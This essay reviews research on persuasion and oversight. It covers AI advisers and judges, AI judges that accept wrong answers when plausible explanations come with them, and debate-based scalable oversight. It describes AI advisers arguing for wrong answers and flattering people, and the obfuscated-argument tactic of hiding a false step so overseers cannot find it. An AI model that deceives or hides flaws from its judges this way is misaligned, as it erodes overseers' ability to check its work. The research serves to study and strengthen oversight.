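The truth's advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. In the statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted, the advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident and about 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident. It grew mainly because people who had started with the right answer were harder to talk out of it when they were more confident. An adviser would talk 82 percent of them out of it at 50 percent confidence, but only 60 percent at 90 percent confidence. Among people who had started with the wrong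 answer, an adviser would persuade 83 percent of the right one at 50 percent confidence and 77 percent at 90 percent confidence.

Confident people who are right often know something that the adviser's argument has to contradict, such as a physical law or a result they can work out. People who guessed have nothing to check the argument against. This fits the results from the exam problems, where people who couldn't find the solution were barely better than chance at judging a one-sided argument.

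But confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In these experiments, 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. A judge who trusts their own judgment only when they feel sure will therefore still often be wrong.

Conversation also seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, conversations persuaded 81 percent when the adviser was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. One-line hints persuaded 25 percent when right and 32 percent when wrong, so the right answers were not simply more plausible in themselves. In a conversation the adviser has to defend its answer, which is hard to do for some wrong answers.

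One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but many people are tempted by day 5. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54 percent of conversations and admitted that day 9 was right. Across all the conversations, AI advisers gave up only 4 percent of the time, almost always when they had been arguing for a wrong answer.

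Such failures may explain part of the truth's advantage. When Jones and colleagues left them out of the combined analysis, the overall advantage was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5, the AI adviser in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. Judges may therefore be less able to rely on wrong arguments breaking down under questioning when the adviser is a newer model, but the researchers had also removed the sourdough question and other hard-to-defend items from that experiment.

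In the fourth experiment, some participants had human advisers instead of GPT-5. In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded 65 percent when arguing for the right answer and 33 percent when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded 78 and 63 percent, and was clearly more persuasive overall. The gap between right and wrong answers was larger for human advisers (32 points) than for GPT-5 (15 points), but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the truth matters less when the adviser is an AI.

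### Who resisted

People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. A person one standard deviation above average on this trait, called need for cognition, was about 4 points less likely to adopt the AI adviser's answer. After Jones and colleagues corrected for testing ten traits, the link was clear for changes in confidence but borderline for changes of answer. Pennycook and colleagues found no clear link between need for cognition and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements, so willingness to think something through may matter more for resisting an argument than for rejecting a meaningless sentence.

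Need for cognition is not of much use in choosing judges. If an adviser persuaded 44 percent of people with average need for cognition, it would still persuade about 40 percent of those one standard deviation higher.

People who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but were no better at resisting persuasion in those subjects. This is a reason not to choose judges by asking applicants how much they know. It is not strong evidence about real experts, because only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced".

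Some conversational tactics may also work on people who could have found the flaw. When an AI adviser flattered someone in its opening message, the odds of persuading that person were about 2.5 times as high. Jones and colleagues didn't randomly assign flattery, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of person or the conversation. GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 did and was still very persuasive, so flattery probably isn't the main reason the advisers succeeded.

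Participants in these conversations earned nothing for being right, which may have made them less careful. But the people who judged the exam problems could earn a small bonus for being right, and they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. A small bonus is evidently not enough to make people good judges of arguments they can't check.

### Accepting the answer and understanding the argument

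A correct judgment doesn't show that someone has recognised a sound argument. For one question in the adviser experiments, participants had to decide which was smoother, a billiard ball or the earth shrunk to the same size. AI advisers arguing for the right answer sometimes claimed that Mount Everest would then be about 0.15 millimetres tall, but on a ball 57 millimetres across it would be about 0.04 millimetres. A participant who accepted the answer counted as correctly persuaded even if they believed the wrong height. Someone who worked out the height and became suspicious of the adviser might have ended up with the wrong answer, despite understanding the argument better.

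These experiments compared people's confidence, trust or sense of being helped with whether the answer was right. They did not test whether people who felt they understood an argument could explain it or find the mistake in it. The neuroscience experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah came closer, because it compared how well people felt they understood a flawed study with whether they found the flaw. Researchers could make the same comparison with AI arguments.

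Jones and colleagues asked participants to write a reason for each revised answer. Independent markers could score whether such reasons identify the step that makes the answer right or wrong. "What if" questions would be harder to answer by repeating the adviser's words. For example, after reading the argument about the integral, people could rate how well they understood it and then say whether the same trick would work with x³ in place of x².

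It wouldn't, because x³ cos x has opposite signs at x and −x, so the exponential no longer disappears. Someone who had followed the argument could work this out in a minute, while someone who had only found it convincing would probably say yes. If the sense of understanding is useful to a judge, people who answer correctly should have given higher ratings than people who don't, including among those who accepted the original answer.

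## Are AI judges taken in by the same things?

People are too slow to check most of what AI systems write, so developers often have other AI systems do it. BullshitBench, for example, tests how AI models respond to nonsense questions. It covers more than 80 models, according to Arena, a platform for comparing models. If 80 models each answered the 55 questions in its first version once, there would be 4,400 responses to grade. Three AI judges do the grading. Developers also use AI judges in training, where the grades influence which answers a model learns to give. An AI judge that accepts too much therefore makes other models look better than they are, and may train them to write whatever it accepts.

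The comparison between AI judges and people is only about whether the same kinds of text lead both to give higher ratings or accept more answers. None of this research shows whether an AI judge has a sense of understanding.

### Pseudo-profound statements and the models of 2023

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave GPT-4 and five smaller models 30 pseudo-profound statements from Pennycook's second study, along with ten motivational quotations and ten mundane statements. The models received the same instructions and 5-point scale as the people in Pennycook's study. The pseudo-profound statements received an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 in the original study, which recruited 198 people. The paper doesn't make clear whether 3.70 is GPT-4's average or an average over several models.

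Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat any rating above 3, the middle of the scale, as a failure to detect nonsense. That standard is too lenient on people, because a 2 already means "somewhat profound". The gap between the models' 3.70 and people's 2.56 is better evidence that the models overrated the sentences.

GPT-4 rated all three kinds of statement higher than people did, by similar amounts, which suggests it has a low threshold for calling anything profound. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the pseudo-profound statements. Two versions of Llama-2 overrated everything, but the pseudo-profound statements most. Tk-Instruct was the exception and gave even the motivational quotations low ratings. The models gave similar ratings to new sentences of the same kind, so they hadn't simply memorised the published ones.

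The researchers also tried ten versions of the instructions. Two of them gave one or three examples of pseudo-profound statements and explained that these were meaningless. With these examples, GPT-4 rated the other pseudo-profound statements about as people had, and its ratings of quotations and mundane statements didn't change. The smaller models improved less. GPT-4 may have used the examples to recognise meaningless sentences, or it may only have marked down New Age vocabulary, which the quotations mostly lack. Testing it on nonsense from another subject, such as the fake physical laws, would have helped to show which.

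The other versions, with instructions to think step by step or to compare each statement with an ordinary one, made no clear difference. But the researchers let the models produce only a single number, so the models couldn't write out any steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

### Newer models and nonsense questions

A search in October 2026 found no repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is a student project, *Can AI Be Profound?* (Thomas, 2026), which examined how Llama-3, a 2024 model, represents such statements internally. A program trained on these representations could sort 600 statements into profound quotations, pseudo-profound statements and mundane remarks with 98 percent accuracy. However, the representations differed mainly by whether the language was abstract or concrete, so the profound quotations and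 the pseudo-profound statements had similar representations.

A version of Llama-3 with further training on human feedback separated the categories less well. Similarly, Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that Llama-2 gave higher profundity ratings with such training than without it. This kind of training may lead models to rate empty language as more profound, but two comparisons within one family of models are weak evidence.

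BullshitBench tests newer models with nonsensical questions. An invented example is how to lower the viscosity of a company's holiday policy. Before the second half of 2025, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's Claude models then objected more than 70 percent of the time, and later more than 90 percent, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to do so.

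The three AI judges, a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, agree on only about 80 percent of responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The benchmark tests how a model answers a question, but a model that objects to a meaningless question may still accept a wrong answer if the explanation sounds sensible.

### Fourteen judges of answers about pictures

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this directly with a benchmark called JUPE. Its main part has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead AI models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen AI models then judged these answers. Each saw the picture, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect"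 verdicts counted as rejections and the other two as acceptances.

The judges also saw the same answers with explanations, so the answers themselves couldn't cause any change in the verdicts. GPT-5.4 mini wrote three kinds:

- A plain explanation gives reasons for the answer. One reads a chart of income per person, says that Pakistan's line ends lowest with Ethiopia's just above it, and concludes that Ethiopia is second lowest.
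- A reasoning text is what the model wrote while answering the question.
- A persuasive argument is a rewritten reasoning text that uses one of 41 persuasion techniques.

On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7 percent when they saw a plain explanation. The table shows the corresponding acceptance rates, along with those for two control conditions.

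| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning text | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text (control) | 54.5% | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation from another question (control) | 25.5% | 46.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

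All three kinds of explanation lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, much as one-sided arguments seem to do with people. They had no clear effect on the judges' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as d′. The 95 percent interval for the change in d′ with plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so these could have made the judges somewhat better or worse. Without explanations, the average acceptance rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5, so a change of 0.2 would be considerable.

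Even after calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted it 36 to 39 percent of the time when it came with an explanation. Some of these reversals happened by chance, because the researchers shuffled the order of the verdicts and some of the models don't always give the same response. But judges reversed only 10 percent of such verdicts when the answer came with generic text, so chance explains only a small part of the reversals.

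### Why accuracy hides the loss

The judges missed many more errors, but their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, which makes about 3 fewer correct decisions out of 180.

One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate while rejecting fewer wrong answers. This would happen more often with answers from a better model. If 90 percent of the answers were right and acceptance rates stayed the same, plain explanations would raise average accuracy from 73 to 82 percent, even though the judges accepted more of the wrong answers.

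Explanations also make the model under test look better. GPT-5.4 mini was right on 47 percent of these questions. A developer who estimated its score from the judges' verdicts would get about 67 percent if the judges saw only the answers and 78 percent if they also saw plain explanations. A model could thus gain 11 or 12 points by explaining its answers, without getting any more of them right.

### Persuasion, length and authority

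Persuasive arguments did not lead the AI judges to accept more wrong answers than plain explanations did. Cai and colleagues had three AI models rate how much rhetoric each persuasion technique added, and these ratings were unrelated to how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. The techniques with the most and the least rhetoric had almost the same effect. A study that compared persuasive arguments only with no explanation might wrongly attribute the effect to rhetoric. However, the model that wrote the arguments was limited to 80 to 100 words and to the evidence in the original text, and less restricted persuasion could work better.

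Other studies have tested AI judges on text alone. Hwang and colleagues (2025), cited by Cai and colleagues, found that persuasive language in wrong solutions raised the scores that AI judges gave them. Tu and colleagues (2026), also cited by Cai and colleagues, found that fluent reasoning can mislead even strong judges. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges respond to what they are told about an answer's source or age, much as people trust a statement more when it is attributed to a scientist. Earlier research found that AI judges also favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves.

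### Empty text didn't persuade them

In the first control, the judges saw a generic text of about 75 words with every answer. It mentions "key visual elements" and "important contextual clues" without specifying them. This text made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so merely adding text that looks like an explanation did not make them more lenient.

For the second control, Cai and colleagues paired answers with reasoning from a different question of the same type. For example, an answer about one chart might come with reasoning about the disease burden in Tajikistan. All 14 judges became more likely to reject answers, and on average they rejected 54 percent of the correct ones. The judges evidently detected when an explanation didn't fit the question, which was possible from the text alone, but they were much worse at detecting when it didn't fit the picture.

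Together, the controls suggest that specific, plausible support for an answer misled the judges and that empty language did not. If so, pseudo-profound statements are a poor model of the bad arguments that mislead AI judges. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" contains no claim that a judge could check, whereas a wrong explanation of a chart contains a specific claim, such as which line ends lowest, that a judge can check only by looking at the chart. Screening out empty language would not remove such explanations.

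One weakness of this evidence is that Cai and colleagues used the same generic text every time. Human raters gave its readability 3.23 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for the reasoning texts and persuasive arguments. The text also doesn't mention the answer it is supposed to support. A fairer test would use many empty texts that read as well as the real explanations and end by endorsing the answer. It might show that such texts do persuade AI judges.

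The results also don't contradict those of Herrera-Berg and colleagues, because a model could rate an empty sentence as profound and still not accept it as a reason to believe something about an X-ray. Researchers could give the same models both tasks to see whether those that overrate pseudo-profound statements are also the most easily misled by explanations. If they aren't, the profundity scale wouldn't help people choose AI judges.

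### When a judge knows the answer or can't see the picture

Cai and colleagues also gave the judges deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93 percent of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84 percent of the wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and about 77 percent when they came with a persuasive argument. Knowing the answer therefore protected the judges largely but not completely. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5 percent of the easy questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about 7 percentage points when a persuasive argument was added.

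At the other extreme, 11 of the judges saw a blank image instead of the picture, so they had almost nothing to check the answer against. Plain explanations raised their acceptance of wrong answers from 40 to 63 percent, and of right answers from 46 to 70 percent. When the same judges saw the real pictures, the explanations raised acceptance by 17 percentage points for wrong answers and 13 for right ones. Explanations therefore influenced the judges more when the judges had less evidence of their own, and they also seem to have more influence on people who guess.

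More visual information could also mislead AI judges. In a separate test with 120 questions about everyday photographs, 12 judges rejected 73 percent of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5 percent of those with a plain one. They rejected only 50 percent when a red box also marked the object named in the answer, though marking the object did not make the answer right.

### Two judges that held out

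Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 percent of wrong answers without explanations and between 63.5 and 67.7 percent with them, depending on the kind of explanation. Its threshold rose about as much with the generic text as with the explanations, so their content seems to have had little effect.

GPT-5.6 Luna started much lower, at 28.1 percent, and rose to between 34.4 and 39.3 percent. It also accepted more right answers, so its discrimination improved. But discrimination improved with the generic text too, so the content of the explanations can't be the whole reason. On the everyday photographs, Luna rejected 71 percent of wrong answers when they came with an explanation and 75 percent when they didn't. Cai and colleagues count this as the same failure the other judges showed. But explanations also reduced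 the share of right answers it wrongly rejected from 14.2 percent to 7.5 percent, so they may have helped it on balance.

More capable judges may be harder to mislead. On the photographs, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by at most 4.2 points with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Luna, but by 20 points on average with the freely downloadable models, which are mostly smaller. JUPE included no Claude models, which object most to nonsense questions, so it can't show whether those models also resist plausible explanations.

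### Telling the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions for ten of the judges. Before the change, these judges rejected 40.2 percent of wrong answers that came with no explanation, but only 24.4 percent of those that came with a persuasive argument. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate for answers with a persuasive argument to 30.4 percent, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5 percent. Warning them that the explanation might bias them or might be persuasive barely helped, and asking them to summarise it first didn't help at all.

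Telling the judges to be conservative mostly raised their threshold for accepting any answer, again, since they also rejected more right answers, 14.3 percent instead of 11.3. The effect varied widely between judges. The instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 23 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point, so a developer would have to test it on the particular judge.

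Working out an answer first might help more if the judge had room to do it. The instructions still told the judges to reply with a single letter, and Cai and colleagues had set each model's reasoning to the lowest level available. This meant no reasoning for the GPT models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest level still allowed some, which may be one reason it resisted.

In a separate test, six of the downloadable models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Plain explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 points without written reasoning. The models also gave higher ratings to unexplained wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning.

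Stronger models could benefit more. Cai and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly with extended reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it answered only 59 percent of the 180 main questions correctly. Cai and colleagues did not test it as a judge with extended reasoning, when it could have compared each explanation with its own answer.

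## What helps a judge notice that understanding is missing?

An AI model that can solve a problem itself can compare an explanation with its own answer. Judges who can't solve the problem need another way to notice when they haven't followed an argument. Telling them to be careful may not be enough, since a warning to be conservative mostly made AI judges reject more answers of every kind. Researchers have tried having people explain the matter themselves and adding a second AI system that argues for the opposite answer. A judge could also take a short test on the argument before giving a verdict.

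### Having to explain

People rate their understanding of a zipper lower after writing an explanation of how it works. A judge who discovers this kind of gap in understanding also has to act on it, for instance by withholding a verdict. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether people who discover such a gap change their opinions on six political policies, including a flat tax and sanctions on Iran.

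In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood the policies, explained step by step how two of them work, and rated those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among the 87 people who gave their opinion twice, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, on a scale from 0 to 3. Some of them may have toned down their second answer because they had just written a poor explanation, so the other 111 people gave their opinion only after explaining. Their average distance was 1.19.

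In the second experiment, explaining a policy moderated people's opinions of it, but listing reasons for their opinions did not. A reason can be a value or a feeling, so someone can call a flat tax fair without knowing what it would do to tax revenue. In the third experiment, people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned for or against a policy. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

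Later studies have replicated only half of this result. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications, two of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. As in the original work, explaining a policy lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it did not moderate their opinions. According to FORRT's record of the replications, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) even found more extreme opinions among people who had set out their understanding of a policy. The later results deserve more weight because the original second experiment analysed only 112 people.

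Explaining also didn't change people's intentions in an experiment on chatbots. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students how well they understood ChatGPT, how likely they were to submit its text as their own work, and how morally acceptable that would be. Then 80 of the students explained how ChatGPT produces its answers, and the other 90 read a university's warning against using it. Explaining lowered the students' ratings of their understanding, while reading the warning raised them, although the warning didn't explain how ChatGPT works. Neither task changed their other two answers.

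Students' intentions may not have changed for several reasons. Most already said they were unlikely to submit such text, with an average of 2.9 out of 7, so their answers had little room to fall. About 36 percent of the explanations covered only what ChatGPT does, such as "I ask it questions and it answers me", and writing one of these may not have revealed many gaps in their understanding. Students may also not care how a chatbot works as long as it is useful.

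Opinions on taxes and cheating depend partly on values, so people can reasonably keep them after finding that they know less than they thought. A verdict on whether a calculation is correct should depend much more on understanding, so these studies don't show that judges would ignore a gap in their understanding once they noticed it. But some people clearly can ignore such a gap, because many participants in the adviser experiments took advice from an adviser they rated as unreliable.

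### When explaining isn't enough

Explaining someone else's words can also change how people respond to them. Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang tested this in three studies, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*. Participants rated a set of statements, wrote down what each meant and why they had given it that rating, and then rated it again.

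| Study | People | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | Pseudo-profound statements and motivational quotations |
| 2a | 143 | Pseudo-profound statements and motivational quotations |
| 2b | 138 | Fake and real scientific statements |
| 3a and 3b | 130 and 112 | Fake and real news headlines |

After writing their explanations, people found the pseudo-profound statements less profound, but they did not find the fake scientific statements less truthful or the fake headlines less accurate. Some of the drop for pseudo-profound statements could have come from rating them twice, as it did for devices. Repeated rating probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because people also rated the scientific statements and headlines twice.

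Littrell thinks reflection works only when people already know something about the subject or when the statement itself sounds suspicious. Someone who tries to write down how health could impart reality to creativity will notice that the words don't fit together. Someone who tries to explain a fake law about photons may also get stuck, but would probably get just as stuck on a real one. In some cases, even after reflecting, people found fake scientific statements that the researchers attributed to famous scientists nearly as convincing as true ones from an anonymous source.

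Technical arguments by AI models resemble the fake laws more than the pseudo-profound statements. Trying to explain such an argument may show judges that they haven't understood it, but not whether the argument is flawed or they lack the knowledge to follow it. Lowered ratings also tend to spread to unrelated items, so a judge who has just failed to explain one argument may become more doubtful of sound ones. The judge would then be harder to convince but no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

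### An advocate for the other answer

Littrell suggests that people might do better if they looked for counterarguments. Judges who know little about a subject will struggle to think of good ones. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system supplies the counterarguments. Its supporters hope that keeping a false argument consistent is harder than exposing it.

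In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. When the debaters were AI models, the figures were 78 and 80 percent. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of their quoted text was repetition.

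*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debates helped non-expert people reach up to 88 percent accuracy on difficult reading questions. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges. When these judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

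So debate seems to help most when the debaters can quote a text that the judge lacks. But a judge of a technical argument often has the whole argument and still can't follow it. Two more recent experiments with human judges come closer to this situation, because the debaters mostly knew more about the subjects than the judges did.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them over three rounds. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, and their topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological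 molecules). Each of their participants judged a single debate or consultancy.

| Questions and debaters | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden story, people | – | 74% | – | 84% |
| A hidden story, AI models | – | 80% | – | 78% |
| COVID-19, GPT-4o | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Little-known developments, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

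In the COVID-19 experiment, debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points over unaided judgment, while consultancy did not improve it. Judges with mainstream beliefs were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy (71 against 56 percent), but the difference was not clear for sceptical judges (69 against 64 percent, p = 0.2). Mainstream judges changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancies and 9 percent of debates.

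The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent suggests. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the debate group started well below that, perhaps by bad luck, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. Comparing the final figures is safer, and these were 57.6 percent after debate and 48.8 percent after consultancy. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, for which the difference has a 95 percent interval of about −6 to 24 points.

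Combining several human judges' answers by weighted voting gave the best result in this experiment, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges did not benefit reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

### Why a single adviser does so badly

Rahman and colleagues report how often judges agreed with the consultant before and after hearing from it, separately for right and wrong consultants. These rates are enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

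| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

The consultant made judges much more willing to accept whatever it argued for, but barely changed their ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. The persuasive explanation in the earlier invented example had much the same effect.

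After debate, judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.75 after division by √2. This is only slightly higher than 0.67, so the judges may have weighed each argument no better than before. They did better because they could compare two arguments and could not agree with both. The calculation assumes that a judge's impressions of the two sides are independent, which is doubtful when the debaters answer each other.

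Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50 percent gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than that baseline, and 0.231 after debate, which is better. They would have scored slightly better still after debate, 0.21, by always reporting 70 percent.

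These comparisons favour debate because the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this by letting the stronger model give its own answer and adding a critic in the debate condition. If the COVID-19 consultant had been right 90 percent of the time and judges had responded to it in the same way, the judges would have been right about 79 percent of the time, more often than after a debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 70 percent of the time.

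The judges accepted 63 percent of wrong answers after consultancy and 30 percent after debate. This rate matters more than overall accuracy if an AI system is usually right but might deceive its users on a few important questions. Arguments for and against an exam answer seemed to have the same kind of advantage as debate.

### A flaw that nobody can find

An opponent can expose a flaw only after finding it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated-argument problem, in which a debater keeps the opponent from finding the flaw by presenting a long argument where every step looks plausible but at least one is false. Neither side knows which step is false, so the opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails.

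Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. An opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge checks a sound step, finds nothing wrong and sides with the wrong answer. Judges can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a correct argument with 100 steps looks the same to them, and an opponent could claim that it contains an error too.

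Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability but doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim and indicates whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

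In the example, the estimator can assign each step a 99 percent probability, which is correct on average. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't tell which estimate to challenge.

The same small doubts also reduce confidence in an honest prover's conclusion to 37 percent when its argument has 100 true steps, and it is hard to show that 99 percent is too low for a particular step. The method therefore assumes that the prover can find an argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the estimates shift slightly, such as one based on several independent measurements that support the same answer. If the only argument for a true answer is a long, fragile chain of steps, the guarantee doesn't apply.

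The guarantee also requires the judge to decide the simplest claims correctly and the AI systems to debate well. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this work as an analysis of the conditions under which such debates remain sound. Even when those conditions hold, the judge may reach the correct verdict but understand very little of the argument, because the judge has checked only one small part of it.

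### Testing what the judge can do

Judges can test more directly whether they have followed an argument by trying to use it. They might predict the outcome of a case it doesn't mention, restate it from memory, or find an error planted in it.

An experiment by Carro and colleagues included something close to a prediction test. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, the debate might be about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The second question would then be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier.

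Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent on the new question. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, but with a p-value of 1.0 this result is no evidence that it does. It isn't evidence against transfer either, because the group was small. The test was also fairly easy to pass without following either side's reasoning, because a judge who remembered a single fact from the debate could answer the new question.

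Restating an argument is easier than predicting a new case, since a reader with a good memory can repeat sentences they don't understand. The task becomes harder if judges have to say what each step contributes, or what would no longer follow if that step were false. Rahman and colleagues already had judges write a justification for their final verdict, and independent markers could score such justifications on whether they show either of these things.

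Researchers can test judges with planted errors even when nobody knows whether the original argument is sound, because a correct step changed into an incorrect one is wrong whatever else is true of the argument. Judges should have to name the step, since one who guesses at random among twelve steps will be right only 8 percent of the time. They should also see unaltered copies, so that someone who reports errors everywhere doesn't get a perfect score. Such a test may well reveal gaps in understanding that judges don't notice, since mentioning the brain made people feel they understood more without helping them find a study's flaw.

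The results can also indicate how far to trust a judge's checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines a person who questions a single AI model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person applies the check incorrectly. If these rates are 30 percent and 10 percent, at most 40 percent of false claims survive one check. If the checks are independent, at most about 6 percent survive three.

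Independence between checks is a strong assumption, because one misunderstanding can spoil all of them. Measuring the two numbers also takes a long test. If a judge finds 6 of 10 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the judge's detection rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent.

### One argument about two hospitals

Suppose someone asks an AI model which of two hospitals is safer for a heart operation. The model answers Hospital A, on the grounds that 900 of 1,000 patients survived there, compared with 840 of 1,000 at Hospital B. The gap is 6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

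All of these figures are correct. But the hospitals' records, which the judge hasn't seen, also show how ill the patients were.

| Patients who survived | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 855 of 900 (95%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| Severely ill | 45 of 100 (45%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

Hospital B did better with both kinds of patient. Its overall rate is lower only because half of its patients were severely ill, compared with a tenth at A.

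The judge can first try to explain the answer. If the task is to give reasons for accepting it, the judge can write that A's rate is higher and that the gap is too large for chance, which repeats the argument without exposing any gap in understanding. If the task is to explain how treatment at A leads to better survival, the judge may notice that nothing in the argument is about surgeons, equipment or aftercare, and feel less sure. But the judge may instead write that A probably has better surgeons, and feel more sure. Rejecting the argument because it names no mechanism would be a poor rule, since it would also rule out a well-run randomised trial that shows a drug works without showing how.

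An opponent arguing for Hospital B who had the records could expose the flaw completely by quoting the table, which the judge could check with two divisions for each hospital. Without the records, the opponent could say only that the patients might have differed, and Hospital A's advocate could reply that both hospitals serve the same city. If the model had adjusted the rates for 100 patient characteristics and recorded one of them wrongly, both sides might be unable to find the mistake.

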